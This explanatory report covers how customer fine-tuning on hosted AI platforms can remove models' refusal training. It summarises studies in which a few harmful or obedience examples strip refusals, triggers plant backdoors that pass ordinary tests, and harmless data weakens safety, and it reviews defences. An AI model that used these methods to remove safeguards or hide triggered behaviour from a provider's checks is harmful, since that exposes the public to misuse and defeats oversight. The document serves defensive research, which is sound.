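# Security Risks of Customer-Uploaded Fine-Tuning Data on Shared AI Platforms

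## How hosted fine-tuning works and who can be harmed

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Several AI companies and cloud platforms sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. A customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them, keeps that version on its own servers and uses it to answer the customer's queries. Customers mostly use the service to get a particular style, format or skill more reliably than they could with written instructions.

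Training data differs from most files that customers store in the cloud because it changes the behaviour of a product that the provider built and may be held responsible for. The provider has usually trained the base model, meaning the model before a customer's fine-tuning, to refuse harmful requests. A customer's examples can weaken or undo this refusal training. They can also leave secrets in the weights, and people who query the model may later recover those secrets. Sharing a platform among many customers, or tenants, also raises the question of whether one tenant's upload can harm another.

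### From upload to query

OpenAI documents the steps of a fine-tuning job in detail, although it is winding the service down and no longer admits new users. The customer prepares a text file in which each line is one example, containing a user's message and the reply the customer wants. The file must have at least ten examples. OpenAI has seen improvements from 50 to 100 examples and advises customers to start with 50, so a dataset can be small enough for one person to write in a day. The customer then uploads the file and starts a job by specifying the file, a base model and a training method.

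Training then takes minutes or hours. In OpenAI's sample record, a job that made ten passes through its data finished about 15 minutes after it was created. The service saves a working copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass and keeps the last three, which the customer can query like the finished model. To check whether the training helped, the customer compares the new model with the base model on examples set aside beforehand. This comparison measures performance on the customer's own task, and shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests only if the customer includes some in the test.

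Providers can check the uploaded file before training and the model afterwards. OpenAI does both. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses and logs only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable".

A model that passes gets a private endpoint, the address to which the customer's software sends queries. On OpenAI's service, this is a model name beginning with "ft:", which the customer uses in place of the base model's name. On Google Cloud, a finished job produces a model and an endpoint inside the customer's own project (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). The provider can still intervene at this stage. Microsoft filters prompts and replies in real time for both fine-tuned and base models, and its abuse monitoring may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review when it detects signs of misuse.

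### The training loss

Training consists of changing the weights so as to lower a score called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example replies, the loss on one example is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target reply, and p is the probability the model currently gives each token, given the input and the preceding tokens of the reply. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The tokens to which the base model gave low probabilities therefore add the most to the loss.

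The training loss counts only the tokens in the reply. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy*, a documentation page for the company's hosted fine-tuning service Tinker, describes the usual implementation, in which each token has a weight of 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 typically marks the assistant's turns. The user's message affects the probabilities the model assigns to the reply, but training does not directly push the model to reproduce that message.

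The formula shows how refusals get lost. A base model that refuses a request assigns a low probability to a compliant reply. If the dataset contains such a reply, the loss on it is high, and training raises its probability. The formula has no term for preserving refusals or anything else the base model did well. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss for a dataset that mixes harmful pairs with ordinary task data, and the loss treats both alike.

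The formula treats secrets like any other text. If a target reply contains an account number, the loss falls as the model gives that exact sequence of tokens a higher probability. Training does not directly raise the probability of a number in the user's half of the conversation unless the customer chooses to train on the whole conversation.

### Adapters and shared servers

A provider could keep a complete retrained copy of the model for every customer, but large models make this expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. A language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, the method gives

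W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers. Together they come to 131,072 new weights, or 0.8% of the original matrix. The rank is the width of the bottleneck between the two, and it limits how varied a change the product BA can make. In practice engineers also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, and they start B at zero so that training begins from exactly the base model. The A and B matrices from all the layers make up the customer's adapter.

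For an input x, the output of the changed matrix is Wx + BAx. The first term is the same calculation for every tenant, so a server can hold one copy of the base model, compute Wx for a whole batch of requests from different customers, and then add the BAx from each customer's adapter. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, takes up 140 gigabytes, while a rank-64 adapter for it takes up 1.05 gigabytes. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), N customers need one base model and N adapters instead of N full models. With the sizes for Llama 3 70B, a hundred customers would need 14,000 gigabytes for full copies, or about 245 gigabytes for one base model and a hundred adapters.

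The saving is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into many specialised blocks. Each block needs its own adapter weights. Chen and colleagues put a single adapter for one such model, the 60-gigabyte Qwen3 30B, at 6.18 gigabytes, about a tenth of the model's size.

Sharing on this scale is ordinary practice. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025) examines a week of production traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company. The company had over a thousand adapters in service, with hundreds on a single popular base model. On one model studied closely, the five busiest adapters took more than 70% of requests. The others each had so little traffic that separate servers would have stood partly idle, so each server held several adapters. Training can be shared as well. Thinking Machines uses adapters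 on Tinker so that several customers' training runs can draw on one pool of machines.

Evidence suggests that an adapter's small size does little to limit the damage it can do. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did on small and medium-sized datasets, which are the sizes most customers use. The experiments used ordinary instruction and reasoning data, but there is no obvious reason why refusals would be an exception.

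On a typical platform, tenants share the hardware, the frozen base model and the serving software, but each has its own dataset, adapter and endpoint. Microsoft states that a customer's training data is not available to other customers and that a fine-tuned model is for its owner's exclusive use. Google Cloud says it runs each customer's training in a separate project and gives only that customer access to the resulting adapter. These are the vendors' own descriptions, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. The calculation for one tenant's request never uses another tenant's adapter matrices, B and A, so one customer's upload does not normally change another customer's model.

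Harm can cross from one tenant to another only under further conditions, such as the customer sharing or exporting the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish a tampered adapter on an open sharing site and wait for others to download it and merge it into their own models. Some hosted services block this route. For example, customers of Microsoft's serverless deployments cannot download the models they fine-tune.

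Harm could also spread if the provider trained its own models on customers' data, since one customer's records could then affect the base model that everyone uses. Microsoft commits not to do this without the customer's permission or instruction, and AWS's *Encryption of custom models* contains a similar commitment for Amazon Bedrock. The remaining possibility is a flaw in the isolation between customers. Servers often cache intermediate results from earlier prompts to save computation, and according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), caches shared between tenants can leak those prompts. Google's Vertex AI platform has also had isolation failures.

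### Four situations

Even if customers were perfectly isolated from one another, much harm would still be possible, because it can involve only one customer, that customer's data and the people the resulting model affects. Most of this harm falls into four situations, which differ in who can prevent it.

In the simplest case, a customer wants a model without refusals and uploads data to get one. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful questions with answers. Its harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests it fulfils, rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. Most of the people harmed are outsiders to the platform whom the customer or its users target with the model's help. The provider is harmed too, since it runs the model and may be legally responsible for the output. Only the provider can be expected to prevent the harm, because it handles the file, the training, the finished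 model and the queries, while the customer has no reason to report a result it wanted.

An honest customer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a harmless dataset for writing database queries, the model's harmful-response rate rose from 0 to 12.4%. Its score on the database task also rose, from 97.5 to 100, so a customer who tested only that task would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded. The harm falls on the customer's users, anyone they use the model against, and the customer, whose name is on the product. Either the customer or the provider could catch the problem by testing refusals before launch. The provider is better placed to do this because it knows how the base model behaved and can run the same test on every job, while many customers will not suspect that training on database queries could affect safety.

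The customer may also be the victim of an outsider who slips records into its dataset. OpenAI suggests historical and logged data as sources of training examples, and logs often contain text that strangers wrote. Li and colleagues say that research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes this kind of access. The outsider may want to weaken the model's refusals in general or to plant a trigger, which is a word or pattern in the input that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Using one dataset built around a trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate on Llama 3.1 8B of 12.4% without the trigger and 92.7% with it.

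Ordinary testing may not reveal such tampering. When the same researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into the database dataset, Llama's harmful-response rate reached 96.7%, but it still scored 97.3 on the database task, compared with 98.3 with the clean data. The customer and its users bear the harm. The customer is also best placed to prevent it, since it knows where its records came from and can keep unreviewed text out. The provider cannot tell which lines of the uploaded file the customer wrote, but it can examine their content and test the model.

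Secrets in training data can leak even without an attacker at the training stage. A company might fine-tune a model on support conversations that still contain customers' names and account details, then open the model to its whole staff or the public. This can harm the people described in the records, who may never have heard of the fine-tuning job. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat attacks that go from the model back to the data as separate from those that go from the data to the model, but they note that the two can interact. Poisoned training data can make it easier to infer whether a given record was in the training set, so an outsider who slips records into a dataset may also expose other records in it.

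The separation between tenants gives little protection here. A model reserved for one customer is still open to everyone that customer lets query it, and encryption protects the stored model but does not restrict what the deployed model outputs. Prevention falls mainly to the customer, who can remove secrets before uploading the data and decide who may use the endpoint. The provider can help with both. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends access controls on training jobs, files and model queries, along with alerts for sensitive information in training files.

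## GPT-3.5 Turbo: ten examples that removed its refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main chat models. That October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on ten uploaded examples had removed most of the model's refusals, for less than $0.20. The paper also found that datasets with no harmful content weakened refusals, though less severely.

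### The models and the test

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's ordinary service, where the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. For comparison, they trained Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, using Meta's recommended procedure. Both models had already had extensive refusal training.

To measure how much fine-tuning weakened refusals, the team wrote or collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. The categories included malware, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The team left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the models mostly complied with those requests before any fine-tuning. No test request appeared in the harmful training data.

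GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 based on the request and the relevant usage policy. A score of 1 meant the tested model had refused, and a 5 meant it had fulfilled the request completely. The study's harmful-response rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it excludes partial compliance.

Four of the authors checked the judge by scoring 400 replies themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 when they only sorted replies into harmful and harmless, and 0.54 on the full five-point scale. Differences of a few percentage points between two rates therefore mean little, but most of the study's effects are much larger.

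### Three kinds of training data

The researchers fine-tuned the model on three kinds of data: openly harmful requests with compliant answers, conversations with no toxic content that trained the model to put obedience first, and public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the harmful-response rate before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
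|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples, ten passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

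With openly harmful data, ten examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals almost as effectively as a hundred. Llama-2 was slightly more resistant, but its ten-example run consisted of only five training steps (updates to the weights). The models had stopped refusing in general, since the test requests were new to them and memorised answers cannot explain these rates.

The obedience examples took more passes to work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate was 7.3% after three passes and 49.1% after five. The researchers tested these models with the standing instructions they had used in training, which could have inflated the result. But the original models scored 0% with the same instructions, so the training caused the increase.

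Alpaca and Dolly represent data an honest customer might upload, and a single pass through either weakened both models' refusals. Further passes through Alpaca did not make GPT-3.5 Turbo worse, and its rate was 23.0% after five. The researchers suggest that overfitting had impaired the model's ability to answer any request fully, including harmful ones. On Llama-2, larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage. The damage also varied by category. Refusals were consistently among the weakest for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a customer who checked only one category could easily miss a problem in another.

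Qi and colleagues repeated part of the test on 520 publicly available requests, this time counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 85.0% of the requests after fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples and 20.2% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, roughly in line with the main results. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate was only 5.2%, against 16.1% on the original test. The size of the effect from harmless data seems to depend quite heavily on how it is measured.

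The altered models also remained useful, so a customer who wanted a capable model without refusals would have lost little by training on harmful data. Fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability scored out of 10, from 8.00 to 7.46. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered it more, to 6.68.

### The countermeasures they tried

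A provider can add its own safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, to every customer's dataset. Mixing 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%. Ten safety examples lowered it only to 72.1%. When ten safety examples were added to the ten obedience examples, the rate fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. The reduction was smaller with Alpaca, where 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% and 1,000 did no better. In every case the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

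OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers, and the check OpenAI ran on uploaded training files at the time stopped none of them. GPT-4, given the same instructions as in the safety test, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score, so a much better filter was already feasible in 2023. But GPT-4 flagged none of the obedience examples, and datasets like Alpaca contain little harmful content for a filter to detect.

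The provider can instead test the finished model, which works regardless of the training data unless the customer has hidden the change. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger. They informed OpenAI of their results before publication.

### Why so little data is enough

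Surprisingly, ten examples can undo refusals that developers used thousands or even millions of examples to train. This happens partly because the training loss has no term for preserving refusals, but that alone does not explain why they disappear within five steps.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation for the speed. They argued that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

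P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the reply's first token. Refusal training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of starting a harmful reply. The second factor, the probability of continuing harmfully after such a start, can stay as high as before. Fine-tuning then needs to restore only the first factor.

Several of their experiments support this. In one, they forced a version of Llama-2 that had never had refusal training to begin its replies with a stock refusal phrase. Its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training can therefore succeed by teaching little more than the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refusal training, began 96.1% of its replies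 to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers also ran models with and without refusal training over the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities they gave to the next token. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where v runs over all possible next tokens, p is the probability from the model with refusal training and q the probability from the other. D is zero when the two models agree. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with this, when the team fixed the first five tokens of Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply to those of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

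They then followed fine-tuning step by step, using the hundred harmful examples from 2023. Llama-2's harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens because the model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening. Those tokens therefore produced the largest weight updates, and the model's predictions changed most there.

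If the early tokens matter this much, protecting them should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying each token's contribution to the weight update by

w = 2σ(−βd), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where d is the rise in the token's log-probability since the start of fine-tuning, and β sets how tightly the method holds that position in place. At the start d is 0 and w is 1, as in ordinary training. Suppose d has reached 2, so that the token is about seven times as likely as before. With β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, w is down to 0.04 and learning has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the setting for everything after the fifth token, w is still 0.90.

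Llama-2's rate after training on the hundred harmful examples was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. A weak constraint on all tokens hardly helped (86.2%). A strong constraint on all tokens reduced the rate to 0.5%, but a model trained that way on mathematics problems solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that the early tokens matter, although part of the benefit came from increasing the step size gradually over the first ten training steps. Without that gradual increase, the rate was 29.1% even with the constraint on early tokens.

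The same idea may explain the damage from harmless data. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with a friendly stock phrase, whereas task datasets usually go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning therefore makes large corrections to the opening tokens, which may also weaken refusals. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but the timing is consistent with it. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, Llama-2's rate reached 22.1% within ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. The gradual start alone reduced the damage from this dataset from 23.4% to 3.8%. It did nothing against the hundred harmful examples, which still produced a rate of 89.4%.

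Refusal training probably stays shallow because it rarely teaches a model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, where a model is scored on its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely corrects it there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically for a similar effect. Under its assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens throughout training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens over the course of a reply.

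Safety training can be made less shallow, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

### What the explanation leaves open

Deeper refusal training solved only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When given a reply that already contained 40 harmful tokens, the resulting model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before. After fine-tuning on the harmless dialogue summaries, its harmful rate was only 2.1%. But the hundred harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%, so a customer determined to remove refusals can evidently train away more than the opening tokens. The researchers could only add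 this training to a finished model, and refusal training that was deep from the start might do better.

The account also covers a model's output but little of what happens inside it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple classifier could detect harmful replies from the model's internal activity. The classifier became more accurate as a reply went on, provided it read that activity at special marker tokens inserted into the text. The model apparently still carries information about harm deep into a reply, where it no longer acts on it.

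Other researchers locate the weakness in particular parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work tracing refusals in Llama models to 50 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and another study in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the damage from harmless data to changes in a narrow pathway that leads from harmful requests to refusals. According to the same paper, a prominent rival explanation is that unusual examples in harmless datasets produce updates that overwrite the weights refusals depend on. These accounts may be compatible with the one about early tokens, since a small set of components could control the opening of a reply, but nobody has yet shown that they all describe the same process.

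### Results on newer models

The 2023 percentages were measured on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, under the checks OpenAI ran at the time, and are not estimates for a current model. But the general finding has held up on many later models.

Ten harmful examples are still enough to weaken refusals in some open models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on ten examples raised failure rates on three safety tests above 70% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and to between 72% and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) weakened refusals in 15 open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, by training on a single, fairly mild prompt. They used reinforcement learning, which requires control over how replies are scored, so a service that accepts only example conversations would not allow this method.

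*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 21 open models, five of which had extra protection against tampering, and searched for the most damaging training settings that left general ability largely intact. Its harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures both whether a model gives a harmful answer and how good that answer is, so it is not comparable with the 2023 percentages. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. Larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion weights and 0.83 at 8 billion. These are worst cases for someone who holds the weights, and customers of a hosted service have fewer methods and settings to choose from.

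There is less evidence for hosted models, and it is somewhat older. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku through the providers' fine-tuning services, even though OpenAI and Amazon were screening the training data. Each job cost about $50 on average. None of these studies tested a hosted model released in 2026.

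## Harmless datasets that weaken refusals, and training methods that protect them

Fine-tuning on harmless datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. A provider that accepts such datasets can look for the examples that weaken refusals and remove them, or it can change the training method to preserve refusals. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small open models.

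### Why harmless examples make a model comply

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began *DataShield* by asking what fine-tuning on harmless data changes in a model. The model might lose its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might keep that ability but refuse less.

The team looked for perceived harmfulness and compliance in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. The difference between Llama 3 8B's average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts gave them a direction that tracks how harmful a prompt appears to the model. They found a direction for compliance by comparing compliant answers with refusals to the same prompts. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so activations can shift along one without shifting much along the other.

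After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations on harmful requests shifted considerably towards compliance but barely moved along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. The researchers conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but has become more likely to answer them. Their explanation is that each training example shifts the model slightly towards compliance and the shifts add up. This part of the evidence is only correlational and comes from one model, but the team's filtering experiments test the idea more directly.

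### Scoring and filtering the examples

If examples differ in how strongly they push a model towards compliance, a provider could measure the push before training. DataShield does this with a compliance shift score:

CSS(x) = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

In this formula, x is the prompt, y′ is the reply in the customer's dataset and y is the reply the original model would give. The function h averages a reply's activations over its tokens in one chosen layer, and v is the compliance direction in that layer, scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how much further along v the customer's reply lies than the original model's. If the original model's reply is at 0.2 and the customer's is at 0.9, the score is 0.7, and training on the example should make the model more compliant.

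To find v, the provider needs a small reference set. The researchers used 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and computed a direction for every layer. They then chose the layer with the highest value of

C = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation along v between compliant answers and refusals, and W is the variation within each group. C is close to 1 when the direction separates the groups cleanly. It peaked at layer 14 in both Llama models tested and at layer 19 in Qwen2.5 7B. With the layer fixed, the provider scores every example in the customer's file, ranks them, discards the top 20% and trains on the rest.

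Generating the original model's reply to every prompt would be slow, so the team used the activation at the prompt's last token in place of h(y). They justify this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between the scores and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. But they calculated the correlation from averages over whole datasets, some of them openly harmful, so it is weaker evidence that the score ranks examples correctly within one harmless dataset. With this shortcut, scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one GPU, while SEAL, an older method that trains a separate ranking model, needed 40 hours on two.

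### What filtering achieved

The ranking itself works well. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12.8% of the direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 dataset. Training on 1,000 random Dolly examples raised the rate to 37.0%, while training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 91.0%. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 2.0%.

An ordinary content filter found examples that weaken refusals but failed to find safe ones. The researchers ranked Dolly with Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text. The 1,000 examples it rated most unsafe raised the rate to 82.5%, but the 1,000 it rated safest still raised it to 66.8%, more than a random selection did.

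High-scoring examples were disproportionately brainstorming tasks and open questions with long answers, while low-scoring ones were more often classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. The comparison did not match the groups for length, so part of the gap may come from training on longer replies. Dolly is also not entirely harmless, since one of the high-scoring examples printed in the paper explains how to fake an illness to miss school.

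Filtering a realistic dataset was much less effective than choosing the safest 1,000 examples. The table shows harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4, judged by Llama Guard 3, for random samples of 10,000 examples.

| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
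| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, but only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original rate. When trained on Dolly, all three models still fulfilled about half the harmful requests or more. The unfiltered figure in the last row may be a copying error, because Qwen's rates on all three safety tests in the paper are identical to those listed for Llama 3 with a different filter.

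The paper reports no task accuracy, with or without filtering, so it is unclear how much filtering hurts performance on the customer's task. A classifier would probably lose little, but a brainstorming assistant could lose a lot, since the filter would tend to remove the examples that teach brainstorming.

### Differences between models and training runs

Li and colleagues found a more severe loss in their own experiments, which they reported in their May 2026 survey. They tested instruction-tuned models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. A deliberate attack using only harmless questions and answers cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 74% to 6%, and that of Qwen3 4B from 100% to 22%. Qwen3 4B refused more at the start and kept more of its refusals, so stronger initial training may offer some protection, but two models from different developers are weak evidence for this.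 The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a useless or garbled reply would have counted as a failure to refuse.

Ordinary training on harmless data did not cause such damage in the same survey. After one pass through 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama refused 95% of harmful requests, up from 82%, and Qwen refused 99%, down from 100%. DataShield's results with Alpaca also varied widely between models. A provider therefore can't tell from the dataset alone whether a fine-tuning job will weaken refusals.

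### Protecting refusals during training

Because filtering leaves much of the damage in place, several groups have changed the training itself. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to preserve a model's refusal training. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of harmful examples, and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) constrained the model's attention patterns. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang and colleagues) instead repaired the model after training.

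All four groups tested their methods on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with harmful examples mixed in. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each method.

| Method | Model | Harmful data | Harmful-response rate | Maths accuracy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Llama 2 7B | 10% | 76.7% → 5.8% | 22.4% → 21.4% | 250 safety examples |
| Replaying stored predictions | Llama 2 7B | 10% | 76.7% → 2.3% | 22.4% → 20.8% | 250 safety examples and predictions |
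| Damping harmful gradients | Llama 2 7B | 20% | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% | 4.8 hours once, 0.2 hours per job |
| Constraining attention | Llama 3 8B | 10% | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% | 0.05 hours per job |
| Repair with one example | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 84.7% → 84.7% | 1–2 minutes per job |

Readers cannot rank the methods by comparing rows, because the groups used different training settings and harm tests. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B produced a rate of 76.7% in one study and 23.9% in another, although the second study used twice the share of harmful data. A low final rate is stronger evidence of protection if the attack was strong without the method.

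The simplest method is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Alssum and colleagues added one for every 20 of the customer's examples. This worked far better than it had on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only a tenth of the customer's data was harmful in their test, compared with all of it in the GPT-3.5 Turbo test.

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Continual learning, the field that studies this problem, offers several remedies. The most reliable in their tests was dark experience replay, which trains on

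L = L_user + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_user is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. For a stored harmful prompt x, z contains the scores the safe model gave every possible next token before fine-tuning, and f(x) contains the current model's scores. The second term grows as z and f(x) diverge, and λ sets its weight. These scores carry more information than the text of a refusal because they also show how likely every alternative token was under the safe model.

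Replay also worked on harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean maths problems raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate to 66.0%. Replay held the rate to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Even when 30% of the training data was harmful, the rate with replay was only 4.8%. The main drawback was overcaution: after training with replay on maths data containing 10% harmful examples, the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

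A related method, learning without forgetting, keeps the model's internal states on the customer's data close to those of the original model and stores no safety examples. A model trained this way refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts, but its harmful-response rate rose from 2.7% when 10% of the training data was harmful to 55.6% when 20% was. Since a provider rarely knows this share in advance, the method would be risky to rely on.

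### Weighting examples and constraining attention

Antibody tries to stop the model from learning harmful examples in the first place. An example's gradient determines the size and direction of the weight change it causes. Before any customer uploads data, the provider trains the base model so that harmful examples produce small gradients. During the customer's job, it then gives each example a score and a weight:

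r = log(p(y | x) / p(refusal | x))

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The score r compares the probability of the customer's reply y with that of a generic refusal. The second formula turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, the setting in the experiments, two examples with scores of 2 and −2 get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the second has almost no effect. The model recalculates the weights at every step.

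The method kept Llama 2's harmful-response rate on the maths task below 1.3% at every share of harmful data tested, from 5% to 25%. It was much less effective on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where the rate fell from 39.5% to 24.2% and the quality measure fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Most of the added compute goes into preparing the base model, which the provider does once. Each customer's job then takes 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

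The weights depend on the model's estimate of how likely a refusal is, so there is no obvious reason they would catch harmless examples that weaken refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested clean maths data, but ordinary fine-tuning on it produced a rate of only 2.1%, so there was little damage to prevent.

Surgery works on the model's attention heads. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head h, Liu and colleagues measured

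d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

where α_h is the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink. Heads with a positive d_h attend to the sink more during harmful answers than during refusals. The method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the average of max(0, d_h) over all heads, which pushes positive values down and leaves negative ones alone.

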